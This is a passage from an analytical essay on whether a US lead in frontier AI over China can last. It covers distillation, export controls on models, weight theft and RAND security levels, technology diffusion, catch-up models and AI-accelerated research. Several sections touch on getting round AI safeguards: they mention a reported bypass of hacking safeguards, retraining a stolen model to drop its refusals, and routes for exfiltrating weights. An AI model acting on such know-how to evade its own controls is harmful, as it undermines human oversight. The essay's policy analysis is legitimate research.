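The student model scored about 50 points higher on easy problems when trained on worked solutions rather than answers alone, but only one to five points higher on hard ones. A model this small may lack the capacity for harder mathematics, so a large Chinese model would probably gain more. Summaries of the reasoning taught the student less than the full text but still helped, so showing only summaries reduces the leak but doesn't stop it.

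Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, and that these gains extended to biology and hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. If so, blocking questions on dangerous subjects would not stop the student model from gaining those abilities.

Distilled text is a small part of what a model learns from. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the total would be about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, nearly 50 times as many. Distillation therefore mainly improves a model that has already been trained on a broad range of text, and that earlier training takes chips, data and skill.

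The volume of distillation does not predict the ranking of Chinese models either. Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than Alibaba's best model. This comparison is crude, since it ignores distillation from other American models and some of the exchanges came too late to affect either model. But it is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy.

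*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing it would not slow Chinese laboratories much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback, mostly for independent laboratories, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Chinese companies could also distill from open-weight models instead. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert notes that the best of these models have become strong and expects their use as teachers to grow.

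Anthropic's *2028* paper is more optimistic, claiming that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its estimate does not separate the effects of the two measures. Distillation probably shortens the lag by some months, especially for companies with little data of their own. If the October defences hold, models trained in 2027 will be a much better test of distillation's effect than any estimate so far.

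A company that relies on distillation must wait until another developer sells access to a stronger model, then collect that model's answers and train on them. Distillation can keep the company close to the frontier, but the company needs another method to move past it.

### Restricting who may use a model

A government can also cut off access to the teacher model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most capable models. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had told officials about a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice,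 so it switched off both models for everyone.

Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, and on June 30 Anthropic said the department had lifted the controls, according to DW. Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

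The order stretched export law in two ways. It treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology, which the department had never done before. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had said in three advisory opinions that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

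The department acted because of hacking. The order probably did little to stop distillation, since Chinese companies had mostly used Anthropic's Opus models, which stayed on sale. A permanent ban on foreign use would block more distillation, but it would give up most of the world's customers, who could turn to Chinese open-weight models. The administration has since moved towards reviewing new models before release. It reportedly finished a "voluntary" framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

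### What a stolen file contains

Access rules do not help once somebody has a copy of a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 22 hours. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within about a week, somebody had put them on a public file-sharing network. This leak was not a state operation, but it showed how easily weights can spread once people outside the developer have them.

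A country that steals a design still has to manufacture it, as the Soviet Union did with the B-29. A stolen model performs as well as the original as soon as the thief has software to run it and enough chips, which are scarce in China. The thief can also retrain it to answer requests that the original refuses.

A stolen weights file does not include the training data, the training code, the results of failed experiments or the people who learned from them. The thief can adapt the model to new tasks but does not learn how to train a better one, so the copy falls behind as the leader releases new models.

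A stolen model is better for distillation than one accessed through an account, because the thief can read its full reasoning and the probability it assigns to each word, and the developer can't cut off access. A skilled laboratory could use it to train smaller models that run on weaker chips and to help with research. East German industries gained most from stolen information when they were already close behind their competitors, as the leading Chinese laboratories are now.

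### RAND's security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of protection by the attacker that each should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
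| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

These levels are difficult to reach because attackers can choose their route. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose head co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct routes, so a laboratory that closes most of them may still be exposed. Even SL5 does not guarantee protection, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to write detailed requirements, describes protection that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

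AI laboratories' actual security levels are not public, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, so any figure for late 2026 is an outsider's estimate. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections close to SL3, aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers but not at some insiders. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed a national effort to reach the top level, which suggests that companies are not close to it.

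### What one theft would be worth

Suppose a laboratory that is L months behind steals the leader's best model and learns nothing from it. The lag t months later is

lag = min(t, L)

The leader keeps improving after the theft, and the thief's own models match the stolen one after L months, where L is the thief's original lag. If L is seven months, the theft closes the whole gap that day, but three months later the thief is three months behind, and after seven months it is seven months behind again. Its average lag over that period is three and a half months, half of what it would have been without the theft.

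A good laboratory would learn something from a copied model, so it would probably not fall all the way back to its earlier lag. How much of the gain it would keep is a guess, but without the leader's compute, more than a month or two seems unlikely. The Soviet Union could keep using the bomb design it had copied, but an AI laboratory would soon need a better model.

A theft would be more valuable if the stolen model were still unreleased, because the thief could have it before the leader's own customers. It would also be more valuable if the thief could return for each new model. If the thief returned every two months, for example, it would never be more than two months behind the leader. Losing one model may therefore matter less than failing to keep the intruder out afterward.

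A model's age also matters less for some uses. A model that finds flaws in widely used software stays dangerous until defenders fix those flaws, even if better models exist. A government that stole such a model for hacking would have the capability about seven months before its own laboratories could supply it, leaving defenders that much less time to prepare.

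## Using a technology widely after acquiring it

A copied AI model works as soon as it is loaded, but a hospital or factory has to change its routines before it gains much from one. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that this slower process of adoption matters more for national power than being first with an invention. If he is right, the lag of several months between Chinese and American models matters less for national power than how quickly each country puts its models into use.

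### Why invention is not enough

Scholars of great powers have mostly explained a country's rise by its leading sectors, the fast-growing new industries that it dominates. Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* instead emphasizes the spread of general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. These technologies raise national productivity only after many industries have learned to use them, so Ding argues that the country that spreads them fastest gains most, even if another country invented them.

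Ding's first case is Britain in the Industrial Revolution. Cort's puddling process made wrought iron cheap in the late 1700s, but iron goods never made up a large share of British exports. In an interview with Stanford HAI, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), Ding dates puddling's real effect on growth to about 1815, after it had encouraged precision machining and iron machinery had spread through the economy. Mechanics' institutes helped by teaching engineering in evening lectures.

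Between 1870 and 1914, Britain, France and Germany were more advanced scientifically than the United States and built very sophisticated machine tools. But American factories adopted machine tools across many industries and used them to make standard, interchangeable parts. Ding attributes this to training. Britain produced too few mechanical engineers, while Germany produced plenty but taught them theory and gave them few links to industry. The United States founded land-grant universities, many with technical programs, and its engineering associations connected different industries. Germany also led in chemical inventions, but American firms spread basic chemical processes through more industries.

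Ding cites Japan in the 1980s as a country that led in new industries without overtaking the United States. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, but computers spread faster and more widely through American business, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

### China's diffusion deficit

In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Ding argues that assessments of technological leadership give too little weight to a country's capacity to spread technology, as distinct from its capacity to innovate. China looks strong on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but by Ding's calculations it ranks more than 30 places lower on measures of how widely businesses use technology. He sees the same weakness in its supply of software engineers. He also thinks that officials who impose technical standards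 early, as China's do, may lock firms into dated technology.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. The reviewers find much of the history convincing but question its practical use. Daniel Drezner objects that historians recognise general-purpose technologies in hindsight, too late to help a government. Ding replies that researchers can identify likely candidates early, for instance by counting how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary.

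Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that Ding never specifies in advance which institutions spread a technology well. He concedes this, and notes that the form of these institutions has changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees. The omission is a serious problem for the forecast about China, because Chinese institutions could work well without resembling American ones.

David Kang argues that Japan failed to overtake the United States mainly because it had far fewer people, whereas China could match the American economy with a quarter of American output per head. Ding answers that he measures power by efficiency as well as size. By that standard Japan came close in the early 1990s, with 85 percent of American output per head and 71 percent of American total output, while China's total output is now around 65 percent of the American figure. But with about half the American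 population, Japan would have needed twice American output per head to match the total. It would probably have fallen short however well it had spread computers, so the case is weaker evidence for Ding's theory than it first appears.

### Aircraft carriers and the cost of reorganising

Armed forces also have to absorb new technology, and Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory describes what that requires. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a state needs money to buy or build a weapon and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to use it. Expensive weapons that fit existing routines spread among rich states. Cheap but disruptive weapons can favour newcomers, which have fewer old routines to dismantle. When a weapon is both expensive and disruptive, few states adopt it and the leaders keep their advantage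 for longer.

The battleship *Dreadnought* was expensive, but other navies already had crews and tactics for battleships. Germany had similar ships in service by 1909, three years after Britain.

Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but the United States and Japan went further in reorganising their fleets around this expensive and disruptive ship. Britain commissioned HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in September 1918. That year it also gave control of naval aircraft to the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not fully regain control until 1939. The United States and Japan commissioned their first carriers in 1922, and Japan used six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

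China bought an unfinished Soviet carrier from Ukraine in 1998 and commissioned it as the *Liaoning* in 2012, 94 years after Britain commissioned *Argus*. A Chinese fighter first landed on it that November. Shipbuilding alone cannot explain the delay, since China was by then the world's largest shipbuilder. A navy also has to train pilots to land on a moving deck and crews to launch and recover aircraft safely.

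### How fast technologies have spread

Economists have measured the pace of civilian adoption over two centuries. They define the adoption lag as the number of years between a technology's invention anywhere and its arrival in a given country, whereas the earlier comparisons of models and chips used the lag behind a leader. Most arrival dates were not recorded, so researchers infer them from how use grew afterward. Use grows very fast just after a technology arrives and then slows, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently.

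Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, applied this method to 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years. Fink and colleagues, using more recent data on 31 technologies, found an average lag of 41 years. The four newest technologies in their data, from the internet onwards, had average lags of two to eight years. The table gives some of their estimates, including how intensively developing countries use each technology compared with rich ones.

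| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Use in developing countries, relative to rich ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years | 74% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 years | 98% |

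The lag was about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, which adds up to a fall of two thirds over a century. Part of this fall comes from limits in the data, since nobody can yet observe a 50-year lag for something invented in 2001. Adoption may also be delayed for decades until a technology's price falls, as with solar power.

The internet reached the average country within six years, but developing countries still used it less than half as intensively as rich ones. For 4G mobile networks, estimated intensity of use is 35 percent higher in developing countries than in rich ones. However, the 4G estimate is based on the number of people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. A government can therefore raise it by financing enough masts, without changing how any business works.

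Countries have usually taken decades to close gaps in how widely they use a technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the gap between countries in their use of a typical technology shrank by 4 percent a year, which would halve it in about 17 years. Gaps closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925.

These delays are costly. In Comin and Hobijn's model, a country's income per head depends on how late it adopts technologies on average. With productivity at the frontier growing 1.4 percent a year and capital earning 30 percent of income, each extra year of delay lowers income per head by

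0.014 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 2 percent

"An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" estimates that differences in adoption explain at least a quarter of the income differences between countries. The fast growth of Japan, and later of South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, coincided with shorter lags between a technology's invention and its adoption. The last four had often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted newer ones about as quickly as rich countries. This fits Ding's argument, although growing richer also makes it easier to adopt technologies sooner.

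### AI Plus

China's government has made wide use of AI an explicit goal. In August 2025 the State Council published its AI Plus plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan set a target for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. These targets concern whether people use a product, whereas most of the market-share targets that followed Made in China 2025 concerned who supplied it. But the plan leaves unclear how officials will calculate the rate, and a phone could count toward the target even if its owner ignores its AI feature.

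JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as concentrating on the most capable models and the hardware behind them, and China as emphasising cheap, good-enough models, rapid adoption at home and exports of its technology. This slightly overstates the difference, since American companies also sell AI to businesses and China also wants the best models.

The available figures do not show a clear leader in use. The surveys below measure different things, and most predate the models of 2026.

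| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| IT professionals whose company uses AI (IBM, 2022) | Nearly 60% | 25% |
| People using generative AI (China's internet registry, June 2025) | 515 million, or 36.5% of the population | No matching figure |
| Adults who have ever used ChatGPT (Pew Research Center, early 2025) | No matching figure | 34% |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 (International Federation of Robotics) | 295,000 | About 34,000 |
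| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2023 (same) | 470 | 295 |

The IBM survey covered IT professionals, who tend to work at companies that already use a lot of technology. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes, and found that 3.7 percent used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023 and 9.7 percent did by August 2025. The choice of survey can therefore change the American figure by more than the reported gap between the two countries. Victor Seow, another of Ding's reviewers, argues more generally that what counts as successful uptake depends on who is measuring and how.

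The figures on robots are more reliable. Chinese factories installed more than eight times as many robots as American ones in 2024, and in 2023 they had more robots per worker. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements, so these figures don't measure AI adoption, but Chinese manufacturers can evidently adopt new machines on a large scale. The weakness Ding identifies is mainly in business software and the engineers who adapt it, which suggests that AI could spread quickly in China's factories but slowly in its offices.

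AI may also need fewer engineers than earlier technologies did. Wei and Solingen ask whether it is a special case because it replaces workers and so drives its own spread. A model that can connect itself to a company's accounting system does some of the work that trained people had to do for electrification. In 2022 Ding thought AI might take four decades to affect national productivity, as earlier general-purpose technologies had. That estimate now looks cautious, though a hospital would still have to agree to change who signs off a diagnosis.

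### The compute that use requires

A factory can use a robot for years after buying it, but every use of an AI model needs compute, so a shortage of chips can limit adoption even where good models are free. DeepSeek reported using an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips to process 776 billion tokens over one day in February 2025, or roughly 430 million tokens per chip.

If 100 million workers each used 10,000 chatbot tokens a day, about 2,300 chips could serve them all at DeepSeek's rate. If each worker instead ran software agents that used five million tokens a day, they would need about 1.2 million chips. Huawei's 910C has about 65 percent of the speed of these chips, so the same work would take 1.8 million 910Cs, or three times Huawei's planned output for 2026.

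These numbers are probably too low. Demand peaks during working hours, and the newest models are larger than DeepSeek's were. DeepSeek also saved a lot of computation by reading over 40% of the tokens from storage, because users had sent the same text before. The difference between the two cases is large enough that the conclusion should still hold. China has enough chips for almost everyone to use a chatbot, but agents working all day for a large part of the workforce would strain its supply. The United States has far more compute, so American firms have more room to adopt agents.

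### Months behind, years ahead

Economists often describe the spread of a technology among users with an S-shaped curve:

share = c / (1 + e^(−s(t − m)))

Here c is the final share of firms that use the technology, t is the year, m is the year when use reaches half of c, and s is the speed at which it spreads. If use in a country starts at 1 percent of c, it takes ln(99)/s years to reach half of c. That is 9.2 years when s is 0.5 and 11.5 years when s is 0.4.

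That difference of 2.3 years is about four times as long as a seven-month lag in models. If the follower adopts at the higher speed, it gets halfway about 1.7 years before the leader, despite starting seven months later. If it adopts at the lower speed, it gets there almost three years after the leader. The speeds are invented for illustration, and the curve counts users but not how much each one uses the technology. For the internet, the gap in use per person lasted longer than the gap in the number of users. Still, a modest difference in how quickly firms change their routines can outweigh the whole lag at the frontier.

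The lag at the frontier matters more where the newest model can do something valuable that older ones cannot, such as finding unknown flaws in software. A few specialists can use such a model, so there is little need for it to spread. In most business uses, though, a firm that has spent two years fitting an older model into its work may well get more from it than a rival gets from a better model that its staff rarely use.

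## Whether a lead in frontier AI can last

How long a lead lasts depends on how fast the leader improves and how fast followers absorb the leader's advances. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps, 1966) models both speeds. The model is too simple to forecast the AI race, but it shows what one could measure to distinguish a durable lead from a temporary one.

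### Chasing a moving leader

Let T be the leader's level of technology, which grows at a constant rate g. The follower's level is A, and the follower closes the remaining gap at a rate c:

dA/dt = c(T − A)

A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy and grows faster than the leader. As it gets closer, there is less to copy and its growth slows. The two countries settle at a distance where both grow at rate g. At that point dA/dt = gA, so gA = c(T − A), and dividing by cA gives

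T/A = 1 + g/c

Over the time lag L, the leader's level multiplies by e^(gL), so e^(gL) = 1 + g/c, and

L = ln(1 + g/c) / g

The table shows the results when c is 0.5 a year.

| Leader's growth rate g | Leader's level ÷ follower's level | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 years |
| 1 | 3 | 1.1 years |
| 2 | 5 | 0.8 years |

In this model, faster progress by the leader widens its lead in capability but shortens its lead in time. The lead in time can never exceed 1/c, which is two years here, and only a lower catch-up rate, c, can raise that limit. Nelson and Phelps thought c depended on education, and Cohen and Levinthal later argued similarly that firms need prior knowledge to absorb new knowledge. In AI, secrecy and a shortage of chips lower c, while distillation, open weights, theft and engineers who change employers raise it.

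The model also shows roughly how hard it would be to reach the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Suppose capability grows at g = 1, or 2.7-fold a year, and China's lag is seven months, within the range of recent estimates. Then c is about 1.26. It would have to fall by a little over half for a 12-month lag and by 88 percent for a 24-month lag. If progress at the frontier doubled to g = 2, the required falls would be 75 and 97 percent. These growth rates are guesses, because AI capability has no natural unit. But whatever the exact rates, the leader has to stop more leaks to gain the same number of months when the frontier moves faster.

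The effects of a single event fade quickly. The ratio A/T returns to its settled value at rate c + g, so with these numbers half the benefit from one stolen model is gone in less than four months.

The model has two weaknesses. Its follower only copies, so it can never overtake the leader, but Samsung overtook the Japanese firms it had learned from. Also, g is set outside the model, whereas AI may now be speeding up its own development.

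### AI that speeds up AI research

If each model helps to build the next one, the leader has the best research assistant as well as the best product. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a way to measure how far this has gone, by which Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, and about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

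IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 percent of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models graded the degree of automation. The share had been under 1 percent in February. Having Claude grade its own contribution is a weakness, though a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise. A more serious limitation is that the share of tasks Claude leads is a poor measure of how much faster the research goes.

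METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check the attribution to AI, which is the most important step.

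In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much help researchers must be getting for overall progress to double. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, and AI mainly speeds up the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour (R) and compute for experiments (E). If the two matter equally,

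rate of improvement = k × R^0.5 × E^0.5

If E stays on its old path, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate of nine to about ten because the easy improvements are made first, so keeping up a faster pace takes more and more work. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two figures are close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and a different exponent on labour would change Cotra's result a lot.

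### A break in OpenAI's record

The other evidence from 2026 concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece (token) of a very large body of text. Developers measure how well the model predicts text it has not seen by its log-perplexity, which is −ln p, where p is the geometric average of the probabilities it gives the correct next tokens. Lower is better.

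In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the average probability of the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it.

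The break may have a more ordinary explanation than the start of runaway progress. *gw's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong, notes that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed a problem, applied a backlog of human ideas and used compute it had already accumulated, so progress should slow once the backlog is gone.

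The early part of the record also makes the break look sharper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same pretraining score. OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, so almost any return to pretraining would have produced a steep line. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz, who reports this concern, doubts it.

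A similar objection applies to METR's finding about Anthropic. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that nobody credited AI agents with that. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled in late 2025. Each company may have had a one-time gain from the same technique, large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is consistent with this. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on the fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

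The speed-up at Anthropic is probably real, but its cause is still uncertain. The cause matters for whether a lead can last, because followers can copy a better training method, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models within months. If the speed-up instead comes from models that do research, the leader benefits first from each new model, and the speed-up should grow with every model.

### Whether the speed-up compounds

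Even if AI does cause the speed-up, AI progress may not keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Any of these steps could be weak.

Suppose that doubling all the research effort ever spent raises capability by r doublings, and that AI supplies effort in proportion to its capability. Then each doubling of capability takes

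2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress fades. If r is 1, the pace is steady. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71 percent as long, so a first doubling of 12 months leads to one of 8.5 months and then one of six. That series adds up to 41 months, by which time capability would be infinite, so some other limit must take over earlier.

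Diminishing returns can keep r low. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The chip industry kept its pace only by hiring more researchers. AI can add researchers much faster than universities can, but running more experiments still takes chips and electricity.

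Davidson thinks METR's report makes the first step much stronger than he had believed, and the other two slightly stronger. Progress at Anthropic sped up even though its training compute did not grow faster, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. The speed-up does not rule out a ceiling on the pace of progress at several times today's speed. He concludes that the evidence "could still go either way".

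A compute bottleneck would slow the leader but might also protect its lead. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The United States has far more chips than China, and if chips set the pace, China can't make up the difference with clever engineers. China has a better chance if ideas set the pace, because ideas leak and its researchers are good.

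### Decisive advantage and the 2028 scenarios

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the strongest claim for a lasting lead: one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technology so far ahead that it can stop everyone else from catching up and shape the future as it chooses. Whether a small lead can grow that large depends on how it compares with the length of the final acceleration. Suppose AI takes three months to go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. A company seven months ahead would finish before its nearest rival began. If it takes three years, the rival would begin when the leader was only a fifth of the way through, and the two would compete for the rest of that period.

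*Decisive Economic Advantage* applies the idea to national income. It simulates a leader and a follower under 4,000 combinations of assumptions and counts the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. Between 40 and 60 percent of runs met this threshold, and in 96 percent of those, faster AI progress driven by better AI was part of the reason. The leader met it by accumulating capital alone in only 82 runs, mostly by reinvesting AI income in chips. The share of runs is not a probability, because it depends on which assumptions the paper varies. The time taken to reach the threshold is more useful. It was about ten years in the median run when AI improved itself, so a follower would usually have years to react. Reacting early mattered more than reacting strongly. Once the leader's income was five times the follower's, even a broad effort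 to slow the leader prevented the outcome in only 12 percent of the self-improvement cases.

Anthropic's paper on 2028 expects transformative AI sooner, by that year. In its first scenario, the US government closes China's remaining routes to American chips and models. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing, and China doesn't gain the capabilities that appear in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the US government takes no further action. Chinese models stay a few months behind, spread faster through China's economy and win customers abroad on price, and Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own research.

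The argument linking policy to outcome is that an advantage in compute grows over time, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods, and so get more out of each chip. This is reasonable, but the paper omits a third scenario, in which Washington fully enforces its policy and Chinese models stay close anyway. Britain's ban on exporting machines and the 1946 law that ended atomic cooperation both had this kind of outcome.

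### The case for a shrinking or meaningless lead

Some critics think the question is badly framed. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) argues that the United States and China, only months apart after decades of AI research, are "in a dead heat", and that rates of progress matter as much as the gap at any one time. In 2017 nobody measured the American lead in months. If both countries kept their current pace for ten years, it argues, the United States would be the one trying to prove it was China's equal. It also warns that fewer foreign engineers are coming to America and more Chinese-born engineers are going home. The returning engineers would raise c by taking know-how with them.

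The point about speed is right, but the forecast looks too confident for frontier models. China has clearly made progress across many technologies since 2017, yet its lag in AI models has shown no clear trend since 2024. A seven-month lag is also only a tie if the frontier moves slowly. If progress keeps speeding up, that lag could separate a model that finds flaws in most software from one that finds few.

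Falling costs help both followers and the leader. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance. The performance effect gives every developer more performance for the same money, so those who spend most still reach new capabilities first.

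Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level falls by two thirds each year, and the leader can always spend ten times as much as the follower. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

and by then the leader has moved on, so the lag stays at 2.1 years. A five-to-one advantage, which is roughly America's over China in the large clusters that Epoch AI could identify in 2025, would give about 18 months. The measured lag is less than half of that. American compute is split among several companies, which use much of it to serve customers, and this may account for some of the difference. Leaks and efficient Chinese engineering probably account for much of the rest. So Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is not absurd as an estimate of what compute alone would give, but only if American policy could stop nearly all the leaks.

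The performance effect weakens when a task has a ceiling. If a model already translates contracts without mistakes, ten times the compute won't improve its translations, and followers soon catch up on such tasks. The lead lasts longer on tasks with no obvious ceiling, such as research or contests between attackers and defenders.

### What earlier leaders did with their leads

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months, about seven times as long as the current lead in AI models. It did not turn this monopoly into a decisive advantage. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control atomic energy and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to accept inspections first. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand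 Russell, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it would not agree, but President Truman did not.

Stalin behaved much as if the American atomic monopoly did not exist. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Truman responded with an airlift and sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the planes were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could deliver them. By the time it had enough bombs to threaten the Soviet Union seriously, the monopoly was nearly over.

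The nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a country can have a lead without using it. It is weaker evidence about AI, for two reasons. A bomb does not help design the next bomb, so the lead did not compound. And using the bomb meant killing large numbers of people in public, whereas a government could use an AI lead quietly, for example to break into a rival's networks, with far fewer qualms.

Britain's industrial lead lasted much longer. Paul Bairoch, an economic historian, estimated countries' shares of world manufacturing output in a 1982 study.

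| Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% | 14.8% |

Britain's industrial lead over the United States, measured per person, ended between 1900 and 1913, more than a century after Arkwright opened his first mill. It lasted that long even though a copy of his machines was running in Rhode Island within two decades. Secrecy can't explain this, because Parliament ended the ban on machinery exports in 1843 and Britain stayed ahead for another half-century. Britain stayed ahead because it moved on to new machines and had more skilled workers than any other country. Its industries also helped each other grow, as when steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal. The lead eroded once larger countries had learned to industrialise. An American lead in AI could erode in the same way,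 since China has about four times as many people as the United States.

### What would change each side's mind

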